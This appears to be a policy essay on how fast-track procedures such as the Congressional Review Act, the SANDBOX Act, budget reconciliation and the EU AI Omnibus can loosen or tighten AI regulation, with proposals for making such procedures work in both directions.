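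Removing a rule can also tighten regulation if that rule had loosened it. One of the three removals Biden signed in 2021 restored methane limits for oil and gas producers by cancelling a Trump-era rule that had dropped them. People tend to judge the Act by the rule it would remove. The campaign group Public Citizen called for the Act's repeal in May 2017, but later urged Congress to use it after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) withdrew its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic (Cato Institute, 2020). Democrats got a resolution to reverse the withdrawal through a Republican Senate, but the Republican House never took it up.

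### How Congress widened the Act's reach

Only 13 of the 22 removals in 2025 followed the usual route. The other nine overturned decisions that the Biden administration had never submitted, because it didn't consider them rules.

Six were decisions by the Bureau of Land Management, most of them plans for what people may do on large areas of federal land. The Interior Department had never treated such plans as rules. In 2025 Republicans asked GAO whether they were rules, and GAO said yes. By congressional practice, such an opinion replaces the submission the agency never made and opens a new window for a fast vote. Congress then removed all six. One, for land in Wyoming, had ended new leasing of federal coal. Another, for North Dakota, had replaced a plan from 1988.

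The oldest of the six dates from April 2022, according to The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025*. Jones and Revesz see no logical limit on how far back Congress could reach, short of 1996, when the Act became law. The same reasoning casts doubt on every other land plan since then that the department never submitted, including plans that support existing oil and gas leases.

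GAO's opinion on the land plans helped Republicans, but its opinion on California's vehicle standards went against them. California may set stricter emission limits than the federal government's if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. GAO had concluded in 2023 that these waivers were not rules. Trump's EPA sent three of them to Congress anyway in February 2025, including one from April 2023. GAO repeated its view, and the Senate parliamentarian advised that the Act didn't apply. The Senate's Republican majority used votes on a different resolution, about hydrogen vehicles, to settle the procedural objections, then voted to remove the waivers. On June 12, Trump signed the three resolutions removing them.

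In 2026 Congress used the Act without an opinion from GAO. A Biden-era order of January 2023 had closed about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota to mining for 20 years. American Action Forum notes that nobody had recognised the order as a rule at the time and that GAO had made no determination. In April 2026 a senator objected that the fast track didn't apply to a resolution repealing the order, but the Senate set the objection aside by 51 votes to 48, according to Congress Docket. The resolution passed the next day by 50 to 49, with two Republicans and every Democrat against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mining Ban Near Minnesota Wilderness Area Repealed by Senate* (2026). Without the fast track, it would have been ten votes short of ending a filibuster.

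That was the only removal in 2026 up to December 3, but Republicans remained interested in the Act. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) reported in February that the effort to widen the Act showed no sign of slowing. On December 2 the Senate's schedule listed a resolution against a California rule on emissions from ships in port, according to Newsroom America.

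Courts offer little protection, because the Act bars them from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Two federal appeals courts heard constitutional challenges despite that bar, but both upheld the Act. California is suing over its waivers, arguing that Congress in effect cancelled a state's rules. Hart-Curran reported no ruling as of February 2026.

### What counts as "substantially the same"

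The Act doesn't define the phrase, and for almost 30 years no court did either, so agencies had to guess what it meant. In 2017 Congress removed a Labor Department rule on when states could test people for drugs before paying them unemployment benefits. The department issued a new version in 2019 that gave states more freedom and explained why it was different, and Congress did not remove it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission had a harder problem, because a 2010 law required it to make oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. Congress removed its rule in February 2017, but the duty to issue one remained. The Act gives an agency in this position one more year to issue a new rule. The commission took almost four years, and its new rule let companies report in much less detail. The ban can therefore weaken a rule even when the agency has a legal duty to issue one.

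The first court ruling came in August 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. In 2016 the FCC had issued a long order on customers' privacy, with one section on what companies must do after a data breach. Congress removed the whole order in 2017. In 2024 the FCC issued a new order on data breaches alone, and telecommunications companies sued.

A panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that it could hear the case because the bar on review covers actions "under" the Act, and the FCC had issued its new order under its ordinary powers. The majority then compared the whole of the old order with the whole of the new one. Data breaches were a small part of the old order but the entire subject of the new one, so the majority held that the two were not substantially the same. It reasoned that Congress could have banned anything resembling *part* of a removed rule if it had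 wanted to. Such a ban, it said, could keep an agency from using even routine definitions because they had once appeared in a removed rule.

The majority added that the FCC would have won even if the court had compared only the sections on data breaches. The 2024 order also covered phone services for people with hearing or speech impairments, let companies choose how to notify customers, and made an exception for staff who acquired data in good faith and did not misuse it.

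The dissenting judge pointed out that the Act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, where a rule is "the whole or a part of" an agency's statement. On that reading, Congress had removed each part of the 2016 order, and the FCC could not reissue any of them. The judge called the changes merely technical and objected that the majority had given agencies an easy way around Congress.

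The ruling may not last. *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition* (Guillén, 2026) reported in August that the full Sixth Circuit has agreed to rehear the case. Under that court's rules, a full rehearing normally cancels the panel's decision, so neither reading is settled law. Critics of the panel had warned of a "national template for agency evasion of congressional oversight".

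### An AI safety rule issued in October

Suppose an AI law lets the Commerce Department raise or lower the compute threshold. In October of a presidential election year, the department issues one rule that lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, adds two kinds of reportable incident and sets standards for auditors. In November the other party wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

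The rule would count as newly submitted around the end of January, and Congress could then move quickly. On January 30, 2017, a member introduced a resolution to overturn a rule protecting streams from coal mining. The House passed it on February 1, the Senate passed it on February 2, and Trump signed it on February 16. At that pace, the AI rule would be gone about four months after the department issued it. Congress was slower in 2025, when Trump signed the 13 ordinary removals between March 14 and June 20.

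The threshold would return to 10^26. The law would treat the rule as if it had never taken effect, so the department probably couldn't punish a company for breaking it before its removal. A developer that expected the removal would have little reason to comply. Members who supported the new incident reports but not the new threshold couldn't keep the reports, because the resolution covers the whole rule.

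The department could have issued the three parts as separate rules. Congress would then have needed three resolutions and up to 30 hours of Senate debate, and might have kept the less controversial parts. But splitting the rule could make the ban harder to avoid. Under the Sixth Circuit majority's test, a department that lost one large rule could later reissue the threshold by itself, because it was only part of the original. If the threshold had been a separate rule, the new rule would be just like the old one. Under the dissent's test, the department could not reissue the threshold in either case.

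AI progress further complicates the comparison. The new administration is unlikely to want the rule back, so suppose the next chance comes four years later. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, models as capable as those at the 10^25 threshold would by then need only about 8 × 10^21 operations. A court would have to decide whether a threshold more than 1,000 times lower makes a different rule, even though it covers the same abilities. Jones and Revesz report that their organisation has argued in court for a narrow reading, on which Congress removes only a particular rule and not the general approach behind it. A rule that tested capabilities instead of compute would probably be different enough under either reading.

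An agency that wants its AI rules to survive should finish them by about the spring of an election year. It loses several months out of every four years this way, and at the same rate of progress, the compute needed for a given ability more than halves in five months. A statutory deadline can also push a rule into the lookback period. Five of the 13 ordinary removals in 2025 were of rules that environmental groups had sued to make agencies finish. Jones and Revesz call these Pyrrhic victories. If the July FRONTIER Act became law on March 1, 2028, its 180-day deadline for new rules would fall on August 28, probably inside the lookback period.

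The agency should also submit to Congress everything that might count as a rule, including guidance on tests and safety frameworks. Submission starts the limited period in which Congress can use the fast vote to overturn a rule. A document the agency never submitted remains open to that vote indefinitely, as the land plans did.

A determined majority in Congress could try to use the Act to remove an emergency order against a single model, or a licence, even though the Act excludes decisions about particular parties. GAO thought that exclusion would cover the California waivers even if they were rules, and Congress removed them anyway.

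Congress could also use the Act to reverse a late relaxation. If Trump's Commerce Department raised the threshold to 10^27 in October 2028 and Democrats then won the presidency and kept Congress, they could restore 10^26 in early 2029. The ban would then stop later officials from making a similar increase. Because the FRONTIER Act's threshold clause only allows increases, removing a rule made under it would always tighten the law.

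### Control over late rules, and over later presidents

Defenders of the Act see it as a way for elected members of Congress to regain control of law that officials make. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 161*, a Federalist Society discussion with the lawyer Todd Gaziano, is subtitled *First Branch Gets the Last Word*. The argument is strongest for rules issued at the end of a presidency, when departing officials can bind the country without facing voters again. Without the Act, their successors would have to repeal the rule through a new rulemaking, which can take years, or find 60 senators to pass a repeal. A minority of the Senate could then protect a rule that Congress had never voted for. Under the Act, removal takes a majority of both chambers and a president's signature, all in public.

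This is a good reason to let a new Congress vote on an AI rule from the previous October. It fits the recent expansion less well, because some of the decisions involved were not last-minute. The oldest land plan, the oldest California waiver and the Minnesota mining order all came out at least 21 months before Biden left office.

It also doesn't justify a permanent ban. Pete Stauber, the Republican who sponsored the mining resolution, celebrated the permanent ban as the resolution's great achievement. "Never again will any Democrat President be able to unilaterally ban mining" in the area, he said in *President Trump Signs Stauber Bill into Law, Ending Biden's Illegal Mining Ban* (Office of Congressman Pete Stauber, 2026). A one-vote Senate majority limited what every later president can do there, including one who wins an election by promising to protect the forest. Restoring the mining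 ban by ordinary law would probably take 60 senators.

Defenders of the ban can answer that removal would mean little if an agency could reissue the same rule the next day, which was the dissent's concern in *Ohio Telecom*. But by then the agency usually has new leaders, chosen by the president who signed the removal, and they don't want the rule back. The ban therefore has little effect for the rest of that presidency, except where an independent agency still has its old leaders. It matters mostly after the next change of party, when it stops a newly elected administration from reissuing the rule. A ban that expired at the next presidential inauguration would protect Congress's decision from a defiant agency without binding later voters.

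An AI law could set such an expiry date for its own rules, or exempt them from the Act altogether, as Congress did for the Federal Reserve's rules on monetary policy. A fast track for approving changes would also help, because a threshold that Congress adopts by joint resolution is a law and not an agency rule, so the Act doesn't apply to it. A fast-track resolution could also lift the ban with 51 senators instead of 60, since the ban doesn't apply to a new rule that a later law specifically authorises.

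## Fast procedures aimed at loosening rules, and whether one can be built to work both ways

Congress wrote the Congressional Review Act without AI in mind. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), which he introduced in September 2025, contains the most detailed fast-track procedure proposed specifically for AI. Like the Congressional Review Act, it targets existing agency rules.

### Waivers first, then a vote

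A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product for a limited time without following some of the rules that normally apply. Under Cruz's bill, which appears in AGORA's database of AI laws as *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a company would ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify particular agency rules. It would have to explain the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. The agency responsible for each rule would have 90 days to answer, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, OSTP's director would presume it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the director.

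The director could also apply for a waiver that any company could then ask to use. Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that if an agency refused, the director could appeal and then decide that same appeal. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it four times, for up to ten years in all.

The waivers could cover nearly any agency rule or guidance document, including rules that Congress ordered an agency to make, but not statutes, state laws or consumers' right to sue. If the FRONTIER Act were law, a developer would still need a safety framework because the statute requires one, but the developer could request a waiver from the Commerce Department's rule on what the framework must contain.

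Every year in early May, the director would send Congress a "special message" listing rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Any member could then introduce a joint resolution approving some or all of the list. A committee that hadn't reported the resolution within ten legislative days would lose control of it. Starting on the third legislative day after that, the House could take it up and debate it for two hours. Congress would have to finish within 60 legislative days of receiving the message. Once the president signed the resolution, the rules would change immediately, without agency rulemaking.

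Unlike the Congressional Review Act, this procedure could be used on old rules and could amend them. Under an earlier sandbox proposal, printed in the Congressional Record in July 2022, the fast-track resolution could only repeal rules.

Kraus writes that the resolution would need only a majority in each chamber, with "no filibusters", but the bill's text doesn't support this. It forbids debate on the Senate motion to take up the resolution but doesn't limit debate on the resolution itself. Opponents could let the resolution reach the floor and then talk until the 60 legislative days ran out, unless 60 senators voted to stop them. The same problem arose in 2019 under a sanctions law with very similar wording.

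### Could the SANDBOX Act tighten a rule?

The word "amended" seems to allow stricter rules. The message must include the director's recommended wording for each amendment, and the bill doesn't require that wording to be looser. But a resolution can include only rules that the director listed because companies had operated safely without them, so a director who wanted a stricter rule would first have to find that the existing one was unnecessary.

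In practice, the procedure could only loosen rules, because evidence of danger would have no such route to a vote. A company with a waiver would have to report any harm to consumers within 72 hours, and OSTP would describe these harms in a separate yearly report to Congress. If a waived rule turned out to be vital, the director would leave it off the list and it would stay as it was. If an accident showed that the rule had always been too weak, or that no agency had a rule on the subject, Congress would have to pass an ordinary bill.

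Cruz presents the bill as a way to free developers from "outdated or inflexible" rules while guarding against fraud and danger to health, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Some rules do fit AI badly. Transport regulations, for example, often assume a human driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the bill, wants to relax a rule requiring lenders to explain why they refused credit, because some models' decisions are hard to explain. Kraus accepts that such rules may need changing but argues that self-driving cars probably need new standards rather than none. The bill allows a rule to be replaced or deleted, and doesn't favour replacement.

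Critics of the SANDBOX Act think it is meant to remove rules. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation", and the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* argues that an obscure White House office could grant "nearly limitless exemptions" with little oversight.

LegisLetter's *S. 2750* shows no action on the bill since the day Cruz introduced it, and no cosponsors from the committee he chairs. The bill will lapse in January, when the Democrats take over the committee. But a similar provision has appeared in the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter to Congress Opposing “AI Sandbox” Provision in CLARITY Act* (2026) attacked that provision in August 2026. The letter says firms could get exemptions from consumer safety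 laws merely by stating that they were small businesses testing something innovative.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

A larger act of AI deregulation came much closer to passing in 2025 through budget reconciliation, a fast track created in 1974 for bills that change spending, taxes or the debt limit. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that tells particular committees how much to save or spend. Each committee writes its share, and the budget committees combine the pieces into one bill. The Senate may debate that bill for no more than 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it. The president can still veto it. Each budget resolution normally yields only one or two such bills.

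Senators may amend a reconciliation bill. When the debate time runs out, they vote on the remaining amendments one after another, often through the night.

The main limit on what goes into the bill is the Byrd rule. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. The Senate parliamentarian advises whether the objection is valid, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A provision that only gives orders to AI companies or states would be struck from the bill under this rule.

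In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into its part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, alongside $500 million for new computer systems at the Commerce Department. The committee approved its part on May 14 by 30 votes to 24, and the House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. The bill would have failed without the yes vote of Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, who said less than two weeks later that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

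In the Senate, Cruz's committee rewrote the moratorium to get it past the Byrd rule. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new broadband money. The parliamentarian allowed a version of this, but many Republican governors opposed it, and so did Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year version but backed out a day later. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment deleting the moratorium. It then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

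The 99 votes overstate the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz voted for the amendment once he had lost. But the moratorium failed because senators could remove it without touching the tax cuts. If senators had faced an up-or-down vote on the House bill, the moratorium might well have become law even if few of them wanted it for its own sake. Because a guaranteed majority vote is valuable, people will try to attach other provisions to any measure that gets one, and a ban on amendments then protects whatever they attach. This is another reason to set an AI resolution's exact wording in the statute.

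Congress can use reconciliation to tighten rules as well as loosen them. Democrats used it in 2022 to charge oil and gas companies for leaking methane, and Republicans used it in 2025 to postpone the charge until 2034. A Congress that wanted tighter AI rules could use it to fund a testing centre or tax untested models, though the Byrd rule would probably exclude a simple requirement to test them.

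Supporters of the moratorium then looked for another bill that had to pass. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports that Republican leaders were offering similar language again by November 2025. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill, and Trump instead directed agencies by executive order to curb state AI laws.

### Europe amends its own law

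The European Union relaxed its AI Act in 2026 through ordinary legislation, but unusually quickly. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. (An omnibus amends several laws at once.) The act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but many countries hadn't chosen regulators, and the technical standards on how companies could comply weren't ready. The Commission wanted to postpone the rules until the standards were ready.

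| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission publishes the proposal | – |
| 13 March 2026 | National governments agree their position in the Council | – |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its negotiating position | 569–45, with 23 abstentions |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal | – |
| 2 June | Parliament's two lead committees approve it | 93–4, with 15 abstentions |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it | 423–57, with 174 abstentions |
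| 29 June | Council adopts it | – |
| 27 July | The omnibus enters into force | – |

Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports the committee vote. The last two dates come from articles by two law firms, Garrigues's *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The whole process took 250 days, compared with more than three years for the original act, and ended six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

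The European Parliament has an urgent procedure that can skip most committee work. It used this procedure in April 2025 to postpone companies' sustainability reports, and the change became law 50 days after it was proposed. Parliament's June 2026 resolution on the AI omnibus cites no urgency rule and records an ordinary legislative procedure that ended at first reading.

The Commission saved time when preparing the omnibus. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), it did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", and its consultations were brief. The EU Ombudsman had already criticised how the Commission prepared some other hurried proposals. The August deadline also put pressure on lawmakers to act quickly, because the unfinished rules would have taken effect if they had delayed the omnibus.

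According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the final text postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Fewer products now count as having an AI "safety component", and machinery has to meet only its own sector's safety rules. Somewhat larger companies now get exemptions that the act had reserved for small ones.

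Parliament and the Council didn't accept everything the Commission proposed. The Commission wanted to let companies skip registration if they judged their own systems not to be high-risk, but the final text only simplified what they must register. The Commission also wanted to drop companies' duty to train their staff in AI, but Parliament's March amendments put a version of that duty back.

The omnibus also tightened the act in places. It gave the Commission's AI Office powers of inspection and banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A fast measure that began as deregulation can evidently gain protections before it passes, at least where the victims are easy to picture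 and lawmakers are free to amend it.

The episode also shows how limited the AI Act's own floor on protection is. The Commission may not lower the overall level of protection when it changes the list of high-risk uses by delegated act. But Parliament and the Council can amend the act by ordinary legislation, and a clause in an earlier law doesn't bind them. Postponing every duty for high-risk systems by 16 months lowered protection during that time, and no one had to show that the overall level would be maintained.

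EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a network of digital rights groups, warns that the industry has learned to use the time before a rule takes effect to reopen debate over duties it dislikes. That seems right, though the delay had a legitimate reason, because companies would otherwise have had to meet standards that nobody had written. American drafters face the same problem, since Congress would come under pressure to extend the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay if the standards weren't ready when it ended.

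### Commissions for cutting regulation

Members of Congress have also tried to apply the base-closure method to regulation in general. The Searching for and Cutting Regulations that are Unnecessarily Burdensome (SCRUB) Act would have created a nine-member commission to review existing federal rules, with the goal of reducing the total cost of regulation by at least 15 percent with little loss of effectiveness. If Congress approved the commission's recommendations by joint resolution, agencies would have had to repeal the listed rules. An agency could also have had to repeal a rule on the commission's list to offset the cost of each new one. The House passed versions of the bill in January 2016, by 245 votes to 174, and in March 2017, by 240 to 185, but the Senate passed neither.

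A milder version came from the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic research group. In 2013 Senators Angus King, an independent, and Roy Blunt, a Republican, turned its idea into a bill for a Regulatory Improvement Commission. The commission would have taken suggestions from the public, picked a limited set of old rules to modify, consolidate or repeal, and sent them to Congress as a package for an up-or-down vote. The sponsors had no cost target, and the power to modify rules could in theory have been used to strengthen them, but this bill also failed.

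Neither commission could have proposed a rule for a danger that no agency yet regulated. The SCRUB Act's target also committed its commission in advance to loosening rules. An AI commission whose goal was to reduce compliance costs would do the same, however balanced its members, because any stricter threshold would count against that goal.

### A fast track meant to stop relaxation

In 2017 Congress created a fast track for the opposite purpose, to keep restrictions in place. Members of both parties feared that President Trump would lift sanctions on Russia, so they passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act by 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate. Before easing certain sanctions, the president must send Congress a report and wait, normally for 30 days. During that time members can use fast procedures to bring up a joint resolution of disapproval, and if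 it becomes law the sanctions stay.

The procedure was soon tested. In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire, along with companies he controlled, including the aluminium producer Rusal. On December 19 it told Congress that it would lift the sanctions on Rusal and two related companies because Deripaska had agreed to reduce his stake and give up control. Democrats in both chambers introduced resolutions to stop this.

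On January 16, 2019, 57 senators, including 11 Republicans, voted to end debate on the Senate's resolution, and 42 voted against. The sanctions law made it easy to bring the resolution to the floor but did not limit debate on it, so the motion needed 60 votes and failed. The next day the House passed its own resolution by 362 votes to 53. Ten days later the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

Majorities in both chambers voted to keep the sanctions, but they were lifted anyway. A debate limit would have got the resolution through the Senate, but Trump could have vetoed it, and 57 votes are ten short of an override. The deeper problem was that the change took effect unless Congress disapproved it. If the law had required Congress to approve the change, the House vote alone would have kept the sanctions in place.

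The law still required the Treasury to explain its agreement with Deripaska publicly and give Congress a month to attack it, and officials may have insisted on better terms because they knew they would face that scrutiny. A similar requirement could matter for an AI rule, but a month's notice before the rule is relaxed is much weaker than a veto.

### Why fast procedures lean towards loosening

Whoever chooses the proposals usually decides whether rules get looser or stricter. OSTP would pick the rules in the SANDBOX Act's yearly message, and it could pick only rules that companies had managed without. In Europe, the Commission alone can propose most legislation, and by 2025 it had promised to reduce burdens on business.

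Companies also gain from a looser rule immediately and can measure the gain. The Commission estimated that its AI amendments would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, more than half of it from dropping the duty to train staff. It had no comparable figure for the harm that the original rules would have prevented. That harm comes later, to people who mostly don't know they are at risk. LegisLetter lists four companies or business groups and one campaign group, Demand Progress Action, as lobbying on the SANDBOX Act.

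Evidence of a rule's costs also arrives before evidence of its benefits. A company knows within months what a rule costs it. If the rule prevents one disaster in 20 years, the first 19 years of data will make it look useless. This delay affects honest officials as much as lobbied ones.

A repeal is also easier to write, because it only has to name the rule, while a new duty needs definitions, tests, deadlines, penalties and an agency able to enforce it. That helps explain why removals under the Congressional Review Act have moved so much faster than the FRONTIER Act. The explanation is weaker when the rule is a number. Replacing 10^26 with 10^25 takes no more drafting than replacing it with 10^27, although companies need time to prepare for the lower figure.

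Fast procedures lean toward loosening rules partly because of the nature of rules and partly because of choices that drafters can change. A fast track for creating new duties would probably be used rarely, even if it were well designed. A fast track for changing thresholds, counting rules and incident lists doesn't have that problem, and whether it favors loosening depends on who can propose changes and what evidence they need.

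### The case that the law already favours adding rules

Supporters would say these procedures correct an older imbalance. Agencies publish thousands of final rules a year without a vote in Congress, and Congress removes hardly any of them. Statutes often require an agency to make a rule by a certain date but seldom require it to check whether an old one still works. Officials who wrote a rule tend to defend it, and companies that have paid to comply may prefer to keep it as a barrier to competitors.

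Removing a rule through the agency is also slow, because it takes much the same work as making one. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify cancelling a rule much as it would justify making one. The Reagan administration had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars without properly explaining why it couldn't require airbags alone. On this view, a fast repeal vote gives deregulation a speed that regulation already has.

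The argument is good for banking, medicine or road transport, where AI products face decades of rules written without AI in mind. It is much weaker for frontier AI safety, which has almost no federal rules to remove. A fixed compute threshold also loosens by itself as algorithms improve, and a procedure that can only loosen rules adds to that effect.

### Building a procedure that works both ways

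The simplest remedy is to let the same evidence trigger a proposal in either direction. Cruz's bill could require the yearly message to cover every rule for which the waivers had produced useful evidence, including rules whose waiver led to harm, and let the resolution strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. A two-way version of the FRONTIER Act's clause would do the same for a compute threshold. Critics of deregulation would lose nothing from this change, but supporters might, because it would give a future administration a quick way to tighten rules.

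Neutral wording doesn't help if the proposer only considers changes in one direction. Paired reviews would address this by requiring the testing centre to publish, at each review, its best case for raising the threshold and its best case for lowering it. If it then proposed only an increase, a minority of the commission, say three members of nine, could send Congress a lower figure based on the same evidence, and Congress would vote on both.

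A chamber is unlikely to pass two opposite resolutions. Suppose the threshold is 10^26, the proposals are 10^25 and 10^27, and each member has a preferred figure and likes others less the further they are from it. If the member with the median preference wants 10^26 or more, so does at least half the chamber, and the cut can't get a majority. If that member wants less than 10^26, the increase fails for the same reason. The second vote takes a few more hours of debate, but it means no administration can keep the other option off the floor. The president can still veto a resolution, so under a hostile president the minority's proposal would often get a vote but not take effect.

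A further safeguard is to require better evidence before relaxing a rule. The SANDBOX Act deserves some credit here, because a trial without the rule provides more evidence than most repeals have. But a trial without accidents is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose 50 companies operate without a rule for two years, a total of 100 company-years, and none has a serious accident. If accidents happened at a steady rate of 3 percent per company-year, the chance of seeing none would be 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. So the trial can rule out rates much above 3 percent with reasonable confidence, but not a rate of 1 percent, which would mean an accident every other year among the same 50 companies. That may be good enough for a nuisance, but it plainly isn't for a risk of mass casualties. For such a risk, "able to operate safely" should mean that independent testers tried to make the system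 fail and couldn't.

Courts can hold an official to a duty like this but not a legislature, as the European omnibus showed. The Byrd rule, a limit the Senate enforces against itself, suggests a partial answer. An AI law could let any senator object to a resolution to loosen the rules if it lacked a published finding from the testing centre, and require 60 votes to waive the objection. In 2025 Cruz had to turn a flat ban into a condition on broadband money because of the Byrd rule, even though his party controlled the chamber. A determined majority in either chamber could still set such a limit aside.

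Republicans would reasonably ask that tightening a rule require the same evidence as loosening one. Agreeing to this for ordinary changes would do little harm, because a centre that wants a lower threshold should be able to show which smaller model is dangerous. Lowering the threshold in an emergency would need a lighter test, and the change would need to expire soon to compensate.

Expiry dates can help either side, depending on what expires. Opponents of a rule that expires can win by waiting, as they have with trade promotion authority. If the relaxation expires instead, its supporters have to defend it again in light of any evidence that has appeared since. Cruz's waivers already work roughly this way, with a new decision every two years, although the director must normally grant the renewal. His repeals are permanent, but a resolution could instead suspend a rule for five years, after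 which it would return unless Congress voted, on the same fast track, to remove it for good.

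## What speed does to the quality of deliberation

A procedure that can either tighten or loosen a rule can still get it wrong, and a legislature that votes within weeks has less time to notice the mistake. Researchers have good evidence that haste shuts people out of lawmaking, but surprisingly little on whether it makes laws worse, as most people assume it does.

### Measuring a law's quality

The number of hours a legislature spends on a bill is a poor measure of how much attention it receives. When the British House of Commons took up the Dangerous Dogs Bill in 1991, the timetable put the detailed committee stage between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m. and the final vote by 4 a.m., according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009). Ministers said this gave members the "equivalent of two full days".

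The number of witnesses has a similar weakness, because they may all come from one side. The number of amendments is also ambiguous, since a bill may attract many because people read it carefully or because it was badly drafted. Under most fast tracks that number is always zero, so it makes more sense to ask how much the drafters changed the proposal in response to criticism before the vote, as in the mock markups of trade bills.

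Later corrections can reveal mistakes in a law, but legislatures mostly correct the laws they monitor, and a correction can make a law worse. Kenneth Baker, who introduced the Dangerous Dogs Bill as home secretary, maintains that the law worked well until Parliament amended it.

The best test of a law is to compare its results with its aims, but this takes years, and the main aim may be to appear active. Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, told the Lords committee that the former home secretary Roy Jenkins considered "Jenkins acts" his best headline. AI thresholds are easier to judge because their purpose is clear. After a year, a testing centre could count the dangerous models the threshold missed and the harmless ones it covered.

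Legislatures hurry mostly in a crisis, when good information is scarce however fast they act. A fair test of the effect of speed would compare similar bills, some passed quickly and others slowly, and none of the main studies does this.

### Studies of hurried lawmaking

The Lords committee took written evidence from seven witnesses and questioned 14. It listed more than 30 bills that Parliament had fast-tracked in 20 years, which one professor estimated was under 5 percent of the total. The evidence was informed opinion, some of it with little support. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called rushed legislation "invariably bad", but its representative could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act as a fast-tracked law that had proved redundant or unworkable.

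The committee also received evidence about a terrorism law that Parliament passed in two days after the Omagh bombing of August 1998. Its main provision allowed prosecutors to use a senior police officer's opinion as evidence that someone belonged to a banned group. More than ten years later, the director of public prosecutions for England and Wales knew of no prosecution there that had used the law. In Northern Ireland, the police had never been willing to disclose the intelligence behind such an opinion.

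Witnesses agreed much more about who gets left out. The Clerk of the House of Commons said that in extreme cases outsiders' ability to comment is "in practice non-existent", and the government's leader in the Lords largely conceded the point. Chilcot added that officials find it almost impossible to resist slipping unrelated proposals into an emergency bill.

New Zealand has better data. Its parliament has one chamber, so the main check on a bill is a select committee, which takes comments from the public and usually has six months to report. A simple majority can vote for "urgency", which shortens the process and can skip the committee. McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee (2012), in *‘Urgent’ Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives*, recorded every use of urgency for a bill from 1987 to 2010 and interviewed 19 participants and observers.

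Parliament used urgency for at least one stage of 830 bills, and bills skipped committee 88 times. Single-party majority governments used urgency most, for 72 percent of the bills introduced between 1987 and 1990. Governments that needed other parties' votes usually used it less, though the share reached 55 percent in the late 1990s.

The researchers then looked for a reason behind each of the 55 bills that skipped committee after 1996. For 19 bills they found a reason, such as correcting an error or preventing speculation. Nine were tax measures, which governments have traditionally rushed. The remaining 27 had no identifiable reason, and some of these made important changes to policy. Only four of the 27 passed their final vote unopposed, compared with eight of the 19. McLeay and colleagues think this difference supports their sorting, but the argument is partly circular because they had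 accepted unanimous, uncriticised support as a reason for haste.

McLeay and colleagues' interviewees gave examples of flaws in rushed bills and said that Parliament often had to amend such bills later. The researchers say they can't tell whether urgency usually makes laws worse, but they do show that governments often skip scrutiny even when there is no emergency.

Haste is less visible in the European Union. Parliament and the Council can adopt a law at first reading if their negotiators have already agreed on a text, usually in closed meetings called trilogues. The share of laws passed this way rose from 28 percent in 1999–2004 to 89 percent in 2014–2019. For *The Informal Politics of Legislation* (2013), the political scientist Christine Reh and three colleagues studied 797 laws from 1999 to 2009. They found that workload helped explain the early agreements, but that lawmakers also regularly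 used them for prominent and divisive laws.

Early agreements don't necessarily take less time. In *Time to Decide* (2012), Dimiter Toshkov and Anne Rasmussen found that first readings tended to last longer when they ended in an early agreement. Negotiators do the work sooner and in private, so the public doesn't see the bargaining, even if the text gets just as much attention. An American fast track that relied on private consultation before the vote would have the same drawback.

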